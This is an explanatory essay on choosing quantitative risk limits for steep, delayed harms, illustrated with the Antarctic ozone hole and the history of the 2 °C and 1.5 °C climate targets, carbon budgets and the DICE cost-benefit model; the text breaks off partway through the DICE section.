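# Choosing quantitative risk limits when harms are nonlinear and appear only after they have begun

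## What a quantitative risk limit is, and why steep, delayed harm makes one hard to set

A quantitative risk limit is a number that people choose for an activity and commit not to exceed, because they expect too much harm beyond it. Examples include speed limits, fishing quotas and maximum radiation doses for hospital staff. Governments have adopted a 2 °C limit on global warming. In 2026, researchers, companies and legislators are arguing over limits on artificial intelligence development but have not agreed on a number.

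Many limits are easy to set, at least roughly, because the harm grows gradually and appears soon. A town that sets its speed limit too high can count the accidents within a year or two and lower the limit. Limits are harder to set for activities that do little visible damage up to a certain level and a great deal above it, and whose damage people notice only after it has begun.

A limit is a chosen maximum. The critical level is the level at which harm actually turns steep or irreversible, whether or not anyone knows where it lies. Suppose an engineer estimates that a bridge will fail under a 40-tonne lorry and posts a limit of 15 tonnes. The critical level is the weight that would really bring the bridge down, which may turn out to be 33 tonnes, or 50. The safety margin is the 25 tonnes the engineer deliberately left between the limit and the best estimate of the critical level. Passing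 the limit, for a time or for good, is called an overshoot. A 16-tonne lorry that crosses without incident has overshot the limit and used up some of the margin. Its crossing doesn't show that the engineer was wrong, though people often conclude this because they read the limit as a prediction that the bridge will fall at 16 tonnes.

The sign on the bridge limits weight, but bridges break because of strain in their structure. Weight is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people limit in place of the harm itself. Most limits use a proxy because the harm is usually hard to measure in time and hard to attribute to anyone. For example, a regulator can't usefully set a limit on the number of cancers a factory causes. A proxy works only as long as it tracks the harm.

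To choose a limit, people need an impact assessment that estimates the consequences of each level of the activity. For a chemical, the assessment might estimate how much exposure a given amount causes and how much illness that exposure causes, and state how uncertain each link is. If assessors can express the result as a formula for the expected harm at each level of activity or exposure, that formula is called a damage function. Someone still has to choose the limit. If an assessment shows that level 3 causes 15 units of harm a year, they must decide whether 15 is too much and defend that decision.

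### Four shapes of harm

How hard it is to set a risk limit depends mostly on the shape of the damage function. The table shows the yearly harm for four shapes at activity levels 1 to 5. The figures are invented, and chosen so that all four shapes reach the same harm at level 5. The last column shows the yearly harm after people raise activity to level 5 and then cut it back to level 3.

| Shape of harm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | After cutting back to 3 |
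|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Convex (quadratic) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| Step at a critical level of 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Step at 4.5 that cannot be undone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If *x* is the level of activity, proportional harm is 5*x* and quadratic harm is *x*². With the simple step, harm depends on whether *x* is above 4.5 now. With the permanent step, it depends on whether *x* has ever been above 4.5, even if it has since fallen. The critical level in the permanent step is a tipping point, beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not readily return.

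Suppose that people will tolerate 15 units of harm a year, and that they look for the right limit by trial and error, going up one level each year and measuring the harm. This works well if harm is proportional to the level. After measuring 5 units at level 1, they can already predict 15 at level 3. If they go on to level 4 anyway, they will measure 20 units and step back, after one year with 5 units more harm than they tolerate.

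Quadratic harm is somewhat easier to underestimate. A straight line through the first reading predicts a harm of 5 at level 5, where the actual harm is 25. But the readings of 1, 4 and 9 rise by a larger amount each time, and the curve is visible when they are plotted, so small steps and regular measurement are still enough to find the limit.

With a step, the first four readings are all zero, which fits a critical level of 450 as well as one of 4.5. Four harmless years also tend to feel like evidence of safety, which makes the fifth increase easier to approve. At level 5 the harm occurs and people retreat. If the step is reversible, the harm is limited to one bad year, and they have learned that the critical level lies between 4 and 5.

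If the step is permanent, they gain exactly the same knowledge but can't use it. Over twenty years, the same mistake does 25 units of harm in the third row of the table and 500 in the fourth. The experiment locates the critical level by crossing it. An agency that manages two hundred similar lakes may accept ruining one to learn how to treat the others, but there is only one atmosphere. For a system without spare copies, the limit has to come from theory, from smaller or older systems that resemble it, or from signs that appear before the step. All of these are less reliable than a direct measurement, so the limit needs a margin.

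### Three lags and committed harm

The table also assumes that harm appears in the year people cause it. Three delays can separate the two: the physical lag from cause to harm, the detection lag from harm to its discovery, and the response lag from discovery to effective action. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag and drafting a law in advance shortens the response lag, but the physical lag is usually a property of the system that people can do little to change.

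When there is a physical lag between an activity and its harm, past activity will cause further harm even if the activity stops now. This further harm is called committed harm, and it makes trial and error a poor way to set a limit, even where harm is proportional to activity. The harm measured today reflects an earlier and usually lower level of activity, so by the time it reaches the most that people are willing to tolerate, more harm will already be bound to follow.

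### The ozone hole

The loss of ozone over Antarctica is a well-measured example of steep harm with all three lags. The ozone layer lies roughly 15 to 30 km above the ground and absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. In the 1930s, manufacturers began selling industrial gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, and later for air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams. CFCs are almost inert near the ground, so they were safe to handle, but they also last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.

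In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart at high altitude and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the resulting chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, releasing the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine is unchanged, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Their warning, based on theory, came about a decade before anyone reported the ozone hole.

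The impact assessments that followed failed to predict where the damage would occur. Studies from around 1985 used one-dimensional models of the atmosphere at 30° N and suggested that changes in total ozone would stay small for at least another decade. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) pointed out that people often accepted such results by default as estimates for the whole globe, and its measurements from Antarctica showed how inadequate that was.

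Scientists measure total ozone in Dobson units (DU), where 100 DU is a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. Springtime values over Antarctica were around 300 DU in the 1950s and similar in the 1970s, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). At Halley Bay, the British station, the October value fell from about 300 DU in 1975 to under 200 DU in 1984. Farman and his two colleagues published their findings on 16 May 1985. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* reports that early-spring ozone had by then dropped by almost half in ten years. Satellite data soon confirmed that the loss covered a large region around the pole.

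Ozone fell so fast over Antarctica because winter air in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is, becomes cold enough for clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from inactive compounds into reactive ones. When the sun returns, chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other (ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂), and sunlight splits the product and frees both chlorine atoms to attack more ozone. Unlike the chemistry described in 1974, this cycle does not need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height. The chlorine monoxide reaction speeds up with the square of the amount of chlorine monoxide, so doubling the amount makes it four times as fast. The rate of a related cycle depends on the product of the chlorine and bromine levels. NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* (2026) attributes the small holes of the years before 1984 to low levels of both elements.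 Once chlorine has destroyed nearly all the ozone at a given height, more chlorine does little further damage, so a modest cut from a very high level brings little relief at first.

The physical lag from the first sales of CFCs to the first ozone losses over Halley was about forty years. The lag is shorter for any single tonne of gas, because air takes only several years to carry it to the polar stratosphere, but the gas then does damage for decades. The two most common CFCs last on average about fifty and a hundred years in the atmosphere.

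The detection lag is about ten years if the decline began in the mid-1970s, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* says, but less than five if it began in the early 1980s, when NOAA puts the first observed decreases. The station had monitored ozone since 1957–58, so the delay did not come from a lack of instruments. The low values looked like an instrument fault. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, Joseph Farman was rechecking a spectrophotometer in October 1983 because it still gave impossibly low readings after coming back from a complete rebuild the year before. His caution was reasonable. In 1958, a photographic method at another Antarctic station had produced values of 110–120 DU, as low as those of a modern ozone hole, and NOAA judges them unreliable because better instruments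 elsewhere on the continent did not confirm them.

The length of the response lag depends on what counts as effective action. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the paper. This was quick, partly because the theory of 1974 had already led to action. The United States had banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, and diplomats had a framework convention in place by March 1985. Countries agreed on the Protocol before scientists had published the results of that season's research flights through the hole, which tied the ozone loss to chlorine. But the original text required only that industrial countries halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out, and the industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996. If effective action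 means this phase-out, the response lag was about eleven years.

The committed harm has been larger than anything visible in 1985. *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (Jones and Shanklin, 1995) reported that ozone over Halley kept falling. The hole reached its greatest extent in September 2000, and the lowest value ever measured over the South Pole, 92 DU, was recorded in October 2006, nineteen years after the treaty. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The same page cites the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Part of the delay comes from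 CFCs still leaking out of old building insulation and landfills, according to NASA. A more recent report, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (ABC Audio, 2026), puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s.

Weather makes the recovery hard to see from one year to the next. The hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026, an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold air over the pole, produced the seventh largest hole in 48 years of records. It averaged 25 million km² over the peak season, according to NASA and NOAA figures reported in Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). A regulator who set rules by the size of each year's hole would have relaxed them after 2025 and tightened them after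 2026, even though chlorine was on the same slow decline throughout. Swings this large also lengthen detection lags, because an early loss can be mistaken for a bad year.

Negotiators limited the production and consumption of listed chemicals, as a proxy for the ozone hole and skin cancers. The Protocol left out chemicals that factories use up as raw material (feedstock) for other products, because experts put the leakage at 0.5 per cent of production and expected this use to shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Communications* which found that the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that emissions are now about 3.6 per cent. At current rates, this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer in the middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven).

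The ozone hole falls somewhere between the table's quadratic row and its reversible step. The damage rises steeply and heals slowly, but it does heal once the chlorine is gone, so late action still worked. Ozone was also comparatively easy politically because few companies made CFCs and substitutes were within reach.

### The parts of the problem

Climate change has comparable lags without those advantages, and the history of the 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits is the fullest record of people turning impact studies into a numerical limit. To set any such limit, people must choose between weighing costs against damage and ruling out the worst outcomes first. With either method, they must then work out how far delay lowers the level at which they have to stop, and how wide a margin to leave because the critical level is uncertain.

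Applying this to AI development first requires asking whether its harms are steep and delayed at all. If they are, someone must choose which quantity to limit and decide how much risk is acceptable. People also dispute whether to set a limit before the evidence is in, and it matters what happens to a limit once people contest, revise or exceed it.

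## How climate impact studies led to the 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits

The 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits cap the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since industrialisation, which scientists usually measure from the average for 1850–1900. The limits largely came before the research into how much warming is dangerous. An economist mentioned 2 °C in passing in 1975, and experts and diplomats kept repeating the number for decades. Much of the research comparing 1.5 °C with 2 °C appeared only after governments had agreed to both.

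### A first guess from past climates

In the mid-1970s William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, was modelling the cheapest way to hold down carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the atmosphere. His model needed an upper limit, and he knew of nobody who had proposed one. As a first approximation, he suggested keeping the climate within its normal long-term range. He wrote that this range was about 5 °C either way and that the present was already near the warm end, so a further 2 or 3 °C would make the climate warmer than it had been for several hundred thousand years. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, identify this passage as the first suggestion of 2 °C as a critical limit for climate policy.

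Nordhaus then took a doubling of CO₂ as his working standard and tested looser and tighter ones. Oppenheimer and Petsonk report in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* that he called the standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and was not certain that even the direction of the desired change was right.

Nordhaus based his argument for 2 °C on the range of past temperatures. An ice core from Vostok in Antarctica later supported it by showing that temperatures far more than 2 °C above those of 1800 had hardly ever occurred in the last 100,000 years. His argument also relied on the judgement that people should accept anything within that range. Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the same natural range includes an ice-covered Europe and sea levels that vary by more than 100 metres. Nordhaus soon began weighing the costs of climate policy against its benefits, which eventually led him to an optimum of about 3.5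 °C. In 2010 he told one of the Jaegers that he had forgotten ever suggesting 2 °C.

### Critical loads for acid rain

Meanwhile, European governments were developing a more careful method for another pollutant, sulphur dioxide. Coal-fired power stations release it, and it returns to the ground as acid, often in another country. Weathering rock in the soil releases calcium and other minerals at a fairly steady rate, and these neutralise the acid. If acid arrives faster than the new minerals can neutralise it, the soil uses up its stored minerals for years or decades with little visible effect. Then acid and dissolved aluminium reach streams and kill fish.

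Scientists defined the critical load of an ecosystem as the amount of pollution it can receive without significant harm, as far as anyone currently knows. In a simplified form:

critical load = minerals supplied by weathering − minerals that must remain in the water to protect its wildlife

Suppose weathering supplies a lake with enough minerals to neutralize 500 units of acid a year, and the fish need 100 units of that capacity left over. The lake can then take 400 units of acid. At 450 it may look healthy for a long time, but a surveyor who has measured the rock can tell that it won't stay healthy. A critical load is therefore a critical level that people can estimate before crossing it.

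Researchers mapped these critical loads across Europe, and negotiators used the maps for a sulphur treaty signed in Oslo in 1994. Respecting every critical load would have cost more than governments would pay, so the negotiators chose a level that would protect 95 per cent of the ecosystems in each map square and aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between 1990 pollution and that level. The maps were based on soil science, but the 95 and 60 per cent figures were political choices, and anyone could see where they were used in the calculation.

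### The experts of 1990

Climate experts tried similar reasoning in the late 1980s, starting from what the most sensitive ecosystems could tolerate. Three international bodies had set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases after a 1985 conference. Its members first proposed limiting the rate of warming to 0.1 °C per decade, based on the expected responses of forests to warming and of coastlines to rising seas. After studying more impacts, including those on coral reefs, they added a limit of 1 or 2 °C on total warming, as Oppenheimer and Petsonk recount.

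The fullest statement was the group's report *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, edited by Rijsberman and Swart (1990) and published by the Stockholm Environment Institute. Its contributors warned that warming above 1 °C could bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" that could damage ecosystems extensively (quoted in Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, 2014). They treated 2 °C as an upper limit, beyond which they expected the risk of grave damage to rise quickly.

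The contributors agreed on their targets and wrote the executive summary at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam. Rijsberman and Swart acknowledged that the estimates were mostly simple extrapolations from linear descriptions of a system with many surprises, and advised governments to review the targets periodically. The contributors had evidence that reefs and forests were sensitive, but no measurement that put a critical level at 2 °C, and their warning about nonlinear responses applied from 1 °C.

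Politicians adopted 2 °C, the higher of the two warming limits that the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases proposed in 1990, but dropped the group's limit on the rate of warming. Human activity has recently been warming the planet by about 0.27 °C per decade, nearly three times the 0.1 °C per decade that the group thought forests could adapt to.

One member, Rob Swart, also published a "traffic light" scheme with Pier Vellinga, in which 2 °C marked the start of dangerous climate change. In *2°C*, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) regard that choice as more or less arbitrary, made to illustrate a method. In *History of the 2°C climate target*, Randalls (2010) traces the number to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had used since the 1970s.

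### German arithmetic and a European decision

In 1992, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 2 commits them to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not define "dangerous". The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) supplied a definition in 1995 for the first conference of the Convention's members, held in Berlin.

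The council started from the coldest and warmest average temperatures of about the last 800,000 years, which it put at 10.4 °C and 16.1 °C. It widened this range by 0.5 °C at each end to get a tolerable window of 9.9 °C to 16.6 °C. The global average was then about 15.3 °C, which left room for 1.3 °C of further warming. The planet had already warmed by about 0.7 °C, so the upper limit was 2.0 °C above pre-industrial levels.

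Without the extra half degree, the German formula gives a limit of 1.5 °C, and with a full degree it gives 2.5 °C. The result also depends on past temperatures, which are uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that the last warm period before the present one was 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. Adding the half degree to that range gives a limit between 1.0 and 2.0 °C.

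The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a council member, later told one of the Jaegers that this line of thought was why the council's advice included the 2 °C limit. Jaeger and Jaeger credit him with persuading Merkel, which they see as the start of the political process that made the number famous.

In 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union declared that warming should not exceed 2 °C and that CO₂ concentrations should therefore stay below 550 parts per million (ppm). This was the first formal adoption of the limit by a political body, and the two numbers did not fit each other. Warming eventually settles at about

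*S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

where *C* is the CO₂ concentration in ppm, 280 is its pre-industrial value, and *S* is the climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of CO₂ causes in the end. Cointe and colleagues give the usual range for *S* as 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with best guesses between 2.5 and 3 °C. If *S* is 3 °C, then 550 ppm leads to 2.9 °C of warming, and staying within 2 °C requires about 444 ppm. The IPCC's 2001 report paired 2 °C with 450 ppm of CO₂. The ministers had chosen a limit and a proxy for it, and meeting the proxy would probably have broken the limit.

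### From 2 °C to 1.5 °C

When EU ministers repeated their support for the 2 °C limit in 2005, they presented the 1996 decision as based on the IPCC's second assessment. Leaders meeting in Copenhagen in 2009 referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. Cointe and colleagues found no such recommendation from scientists. The IPCC had mentioned 2 °C in 2001, but as a limit the EU had adopted.

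Evidence had nevertheless accumulated. A 2001 study by Martin Parry and colleagues estimated how many people climate change would expose to hunger, flooding, malaria and water shortage. The number exposed to water shortage rose so steeply with warming that it seemed to justify a limit of 1.5 °C. The economist Richard Tol objected that the estimate left out people's ability to respond, for example by storing water. A 2003 review by Bill Hare concluded that the risks to ecosystems, food and water increase very substantially above 2 °C. These studies supported a low limit but did not show that it should be 2.0 °C rather than 1.7 or 2.3 °C.

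The Copenhagen conference only took note of the leaders' accord. Governments formally adopted 2 °C a year later in Cancún and agreed to review whether it was adequate. Small island states had already called the limit insufficient because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. From 2013 to 2015, experts and government delegates met in the Structured Expert Dialogue. Its final report recommended treating 2 °C as a "defence line" and regarding less warming as preferable, and it rejected the "guardrail" idea that warming up to 2 °C is safe. The report also acknowledged that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust.

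Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues reported in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that, by then, less than 1 °C of warming had already affected most regions and more than a hundred countries supported a 1.5 °C limit. They also described a choice that impact studies cannot settle. Because risk differs from place to place, a limit based on the global average would leave half the world in danger, while a limit that would protect everyone was probably passed some time ago.

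In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. They then asked the IPCC to report on what 1.5 °C of warming would mean. The resulting 2018 report assessed around 6,000 publications, most of them only a few years old (IPCC, 2022).

The authors found clear differences between the two levels. The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* projects substantially hotter extreme days in all land regions at 2 °C, more heavy rain in some regions, and a drier Mediterranean. Coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5 °C and by more than 99 per cent at 2 °C. The supplementary tables of the IPCC (2018) give the share of species that would lose more than half of the area with a suitable climate:

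| Group | At 1.5 °C | At 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 6% (range 1–18) | 18% (range 6–35) |
| Plants | 8% (range 4–15) | 16% (range 9–28) |
| Vertebrates | 4% (range 2–9) | 8% (range 4–16) |

Warming increases by a third from the 1.5 °C column to the 2 °C column, while the losses double or triple. If harm were quadratic, the losses would grow by a factor of only 1.8. On the central figures, losses of plants and vertebrates grow with roughly the 2.4th power of warming, and losses of insects with the 3.8th. Two points can't determine the shape of a curve, and the ranges are wide, but the pattern is steeper than quadratic and shows no sudden step. It supports the claim that 1.5 °C is considerably less harmful than 2 °C, but would equally support the claim that 1.2 °C is less harmful than 1.5 °C.

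### The "reasons for concern" diagram

To compare harms as different as dead reefs and lost income, the IPCC has used the same type of diagram since 2001. It consists of vertical bars against a temperature scale, one for each of five "reasons for concern":

- unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and Arctic communities
- extreme weather events
- the distribution of impacts, meaning how far they fall on particular groups and places
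- global aggregate impacts, such as total economic damage and loss of biodiversity
- large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

The colours show the additional risk from climate change. White means no detectable effect. Yellow means moderate risk, with impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change. Red means high risk, with severe and widespread impacts, and purple means very high risk, where the severe impacts are also hard to reverse or adapt to. Because the colours blend into each other, people call the bars "burning embers". The Guardian's *Rising temperatures, rising risks* (2018) shows a version with further bars for individual systems, including crop yields, river flooding and tourism.

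IPCC authors set the colours by judgement rather than with a model. They review the published studies for each bar, propose the temperatures at which one colour changes to the next, and state how confident they are. In recent assessments they have made this process more formal by giving individual estimates before discussing them as a group. They draw their evidence from the studies, but they must judge for themselves what counts as "severe" and how to combine different harms, such as the loss of a reef and the loss of a harvest.

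In the 2001 diagram, most of the bars turned red at around 2 °C, which seemed to confirm the limit. But the scale started from 1990, when the planet had already warmed by about 0.6 °C, so the red began at roughly 2.6 °C above pre-industrial levels. Since then the authors have moved many of the transitions down. For four of the five bars, they judged the risk at 2 °C to be greater in 2018 than in their previous assessment of 2014:

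| Reason for concern | Transition | 2014 assessment | 2018 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | High to very high | about 2.6 °C | 1.5–2 °C |
| Distribution of impacts | Moderate to high | 1.6–2.6 °C | 1.5–2 °C |
| Global aggregate impacts | Moderate to high | about 3.6 °C | 1.5–2.5 °C |
| Large-scale singular events | High risk reached | about 4 °C | 2.5 °C |

The revisions had specific reasons, such as new observations and models of the West Antarctic ice sheet and new evidence about corals. They are still worrying for anyone who sets a limit from such a diagram, because if experts can move the start of high risk from 4 °C to 2.5 °C in four years, the next revision may be large too. So far, most of the large revisions have lowered the temperature at which they place a given level of risk.

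### Estimates of climate tipping points

The bar for large-scale singular events summarises systems that may each have their own tipping point. The most widely used estimates come from David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, who reviewed more than 200 studies in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). They combined models, recent observations and evidence from past climates, and gave a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for sixteen systems. The table shows seven of them:

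| System | Best estimate | Range | Time for the change to play out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.0 °C | about 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.0 °C | about 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C | about 2,000 years |
| Abrupt thaw of northern permafrost | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.3 °C | about 200 years |
| Sinking of surface water in the Labrador Sea | 1.8 °C | 1.1–3.8 °C | about 10 years |
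| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0–6.0 °C | about 100 years |
| Main Atlantic overturning current | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C | about 50 years |

The ranges depend on both calculation and expert judgement, and they are wider than the half degree that governments argued over in Paris. The Atlantic current might fail below 1.5 °C or survive until 8 °C. Greenland may already be past its critical level, but no one could tell yet because the ice would take thousands of years to melt.

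The best estimates for four of the seven systems are 1.5 °C, the lower Paris limit, and a fifth is between 1.5 °C and 2 °C. A limit of 1.5 °C therefore leaves no safety margin for reefs or either of the two ice sheets, and a limit of 2 °C exceeds their best estimates by 0.5 °C. Both limits are at least 1.5 °C below the best estimates for the Amazon and the Atlantic current, but the bottom of the range for the current is below both limits.

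In October 2025, a large international group of researchers published the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which lowered the best estimate of the tipping point for tropical reefs to 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Warming had already reached about 1.4 °C, and the researchers concluded that the reefs were passing their tipping point. They also warned that the Amazon could reach one at 1.5 to 2 °C if deforestation continues.

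### From a temperature to an amount of carbon

To make a temperature limit usable, scientists had to connect it to something governments can control, because nobody can set the Earth's temperature directly.

Global warming rises almost linearly with the total CO₂ people have emitted, because several effects roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne in the atmosphere traps a little less heat than the one before, but as emissions add up, the oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of the CO₂ and the oceans take up heat less readily. The IPCC's 2021 estimate is 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

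Knutti and colleagues draw out what follows. Every temperature limit implies a maximum total of CO₂, each tonne counts the same wherever and whenever people emit it, and net emissions must fall to about zero at some point to stop the warming. Cutting emissions by half and holding them there would only slow it down. The amount that people can still emit within a limit is the remaining carbon budget:

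budget = (*T*<sub>limit</sub> − *T*<sub>now</sub> − *T*<sub>other</sub> − *T*<sub>after</sub>) / *k* − *E*

*T*<sub>limit</sub> is the chosen limit, and *T*<sub>now</sub> is the warming that people have caused so far. *T*<sub>other</sub> is the future warming expected from methane and other pollutants besides CO₂. *T*<sub>after</sub> is any further warming after CO₂ emissions reach zero, and the best estimate of it is about zero. *k* is the warming per tonne of CO₂, and *E* allows for the CO₂ and methane that thawing soils and similar feedbacks will release.

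Human-caused warming was about 1.36 °C in 2024, according to the yearly *Indicators of Global Climate Change* by Piers Forster and colleagues. At 0.27 °C per decade, it would have reached about 1.39 °C by the end of 2025, which is 0.11 °C below the 1.5 °C limit. If CO₂ were the only cause of future warming, at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, about 244 billion tonnes could still be emitted before reaching the limit. If we reserve 0.03 °C for other pollutants, as an illustration, and keep *E* at zero, this falls to about 178 billion tonnes.

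The *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, by an international team led by Pierre Friedlingstein, arrived at a similar figure with much more elaborate methods. The team estimated that from January 2026 people could emit another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C, or 1,055 billion tonnes for the same chance of staying within 2 °C. At the current rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, these amounts would last about four and twenty-five years.

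So little of the 1.5 °C budget is left that small errors now matter a great deal. If the estimate of past warming is wrong by 0.05 °C, the remaining budget changes by 111 billion tonnes, about two thirds of one team's estimate of the total left. Forster and colleagues' estimate of 130 billion tonnes from January 2025 would leave about 88 billion after another year of emissions, roughly half of the other team's figure.

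The phrase "an even chance" also conceals a choice. The IPCC's 2021 report gave these budgets, in billions of tonnes of CO₂ from January 2020:

| Limit | 50% chance of staying within it | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 2 °C | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

The percentages mainly reflect uncertainty about the warming per tonne. Aiming for an 83 per cent chance of keeping to 1.5 °C, rather than an even chance, reduces the budget by 200 billion tonnes, nearly five years of emissions at the current rate. People have emitted about 250 billion tonnes since 2020, which would leave only 50 billion in the 83 per cent column even before later revisions. A limit of 1.5 °C is incomplete without a probability of keeping to it, and the Paris Agreement does not give one.

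### Is 2 °C a scientific limit?

In their 2014 *Nature* article *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal*, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel argued that the limit had become practically unachievable and let governments claim to be acting while they did very little. They also considered surface temperature a poor measure of the stress on the climate, because it had hardly risen for sixteen years while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They wanted governments to track a set of "vital signs", including CO₂ concentrations and ocean heat content.

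The objection to using temperature is weaker now, because surface warming resumed soon after it was made. Knutti and colleagues also describe drawbacks of the alternatives. Temperatures and impacts would keep changing for decades even if greenhouse gas concentrations stayed constant. Records of ocean heat are short, and the deep ocean warms centuries later than the surface. Global temperature has been recorded for more than a century, is clearly linked to both emissions and damage, and is a measure most people understand immediately. It doesn't capture ocean acidification or the speed of change, but Knutti and colleagues judge it the best single quantity to limit.

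Knutti and colleagues write that no scientific assessment has clearly justified or defended 2 °C as safe. Most physical changes in the climate, when added up for the whole planet, are unlikely to be strongly nonlinear below 4 °C, but the damage they cause probably is. For example, very hot days become about six times as common in a world 1 °C warmer and more than twenty times as common at 2 °C, although the hottest days warm roughly in line with the average. A fixed threshold, such as the heat a crop can survive, turns a steady shift in the weather into a steep rise in harm. But crops, cities and reefs have different thresholds, and Knutti and colleagues see little evidence so far that these add up to one critical level for the planet.

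Schellnhuber, Stefan Rahmstorf and Ricarda Winkelmann answered the critics in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (2016). They compared the Paris range with the estimated tipping points of individual systems. Some systems, such as coral reefs and possibly the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, are at risk within the range, while many others are likely to tip only well above it. They argued that a limit between 1.5 and 2 °C reflects the science because it keeps the number of lost systems small, and that it was still technically and economically achievable.

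The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Schellnhuber and his co-authors show that it is reasonable to stop warming somewhere around 1.5 to 2 °C, which Knutti and colleagues don't deny. But Schellnhuber's paper does not show that 2 °C is safe, and later estimates for reefs and ice sheets make that harder to believe than it was in 2016. The evidence supports a steep rise in risk that is already under way, with several critical levels at uncertain temperatures. The choice of an exact limit therefore depends on how much people are willing to lose and to spend.

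Jaeger and Jaeger defend 2 °C on other grounds, as a focal point that many parties can settle on because each expects the others to do the same. For example, it matters more that drivers all keep to the same side of the road than which side they choose. Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the UK's Met Office, compares 2 °C to a speed limit, according to Carbon Brief. The danger at a given speed depends on the road, the weather and the car, but nobody could enforce a separate limit for each combination, so authorities choose a simple number from experience and judgement.

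A focal point needs to be simple and stable, and it doesn't need to coincide with a critical level. This is why diplomats could organise thirty years of negotiations around the 2 °C limit despite its weak origins. But the limit is easy to misread as a critical level, and many people assumed that any warming below 2 °C was safe.

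## Two ways to derive a number: weighing costs against damage, or ruling out the worst outcomes

If the choice of a limit depends on how much people are willing to lose and to spend, they can use cost-benefit analysis to try to express both in money and find the best balance. Alternatively, they can first decide which outcomes are intolerable and then work out which courses of action avoid them. A limit set this way, without first weighing costs against benefits, is called a guardrail. The German council's 1995 limit of 2 °C was a guardrail. Cost-benefit analysts, using versions of a single model, have arrived at values from 1.4 °C to 3.5 °C.

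### How the DICE model finds an optimum

That model is DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, the economist who had suggested 2 °C in passing in the 1970s, published the first version in 1992 and has revised it several times since. The US government and others have used it to estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does.

DICE treats the world as one economy with one temperature and moves forward in steps of five years. In each step, people produce goods and emit greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet after a delay, and the warming destroys part of the output. People can spend another part on cutting emissions, and they consume or invest what remains:

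remaining output = gross output × (1 − damage) × (1 − cost of emission cuts)

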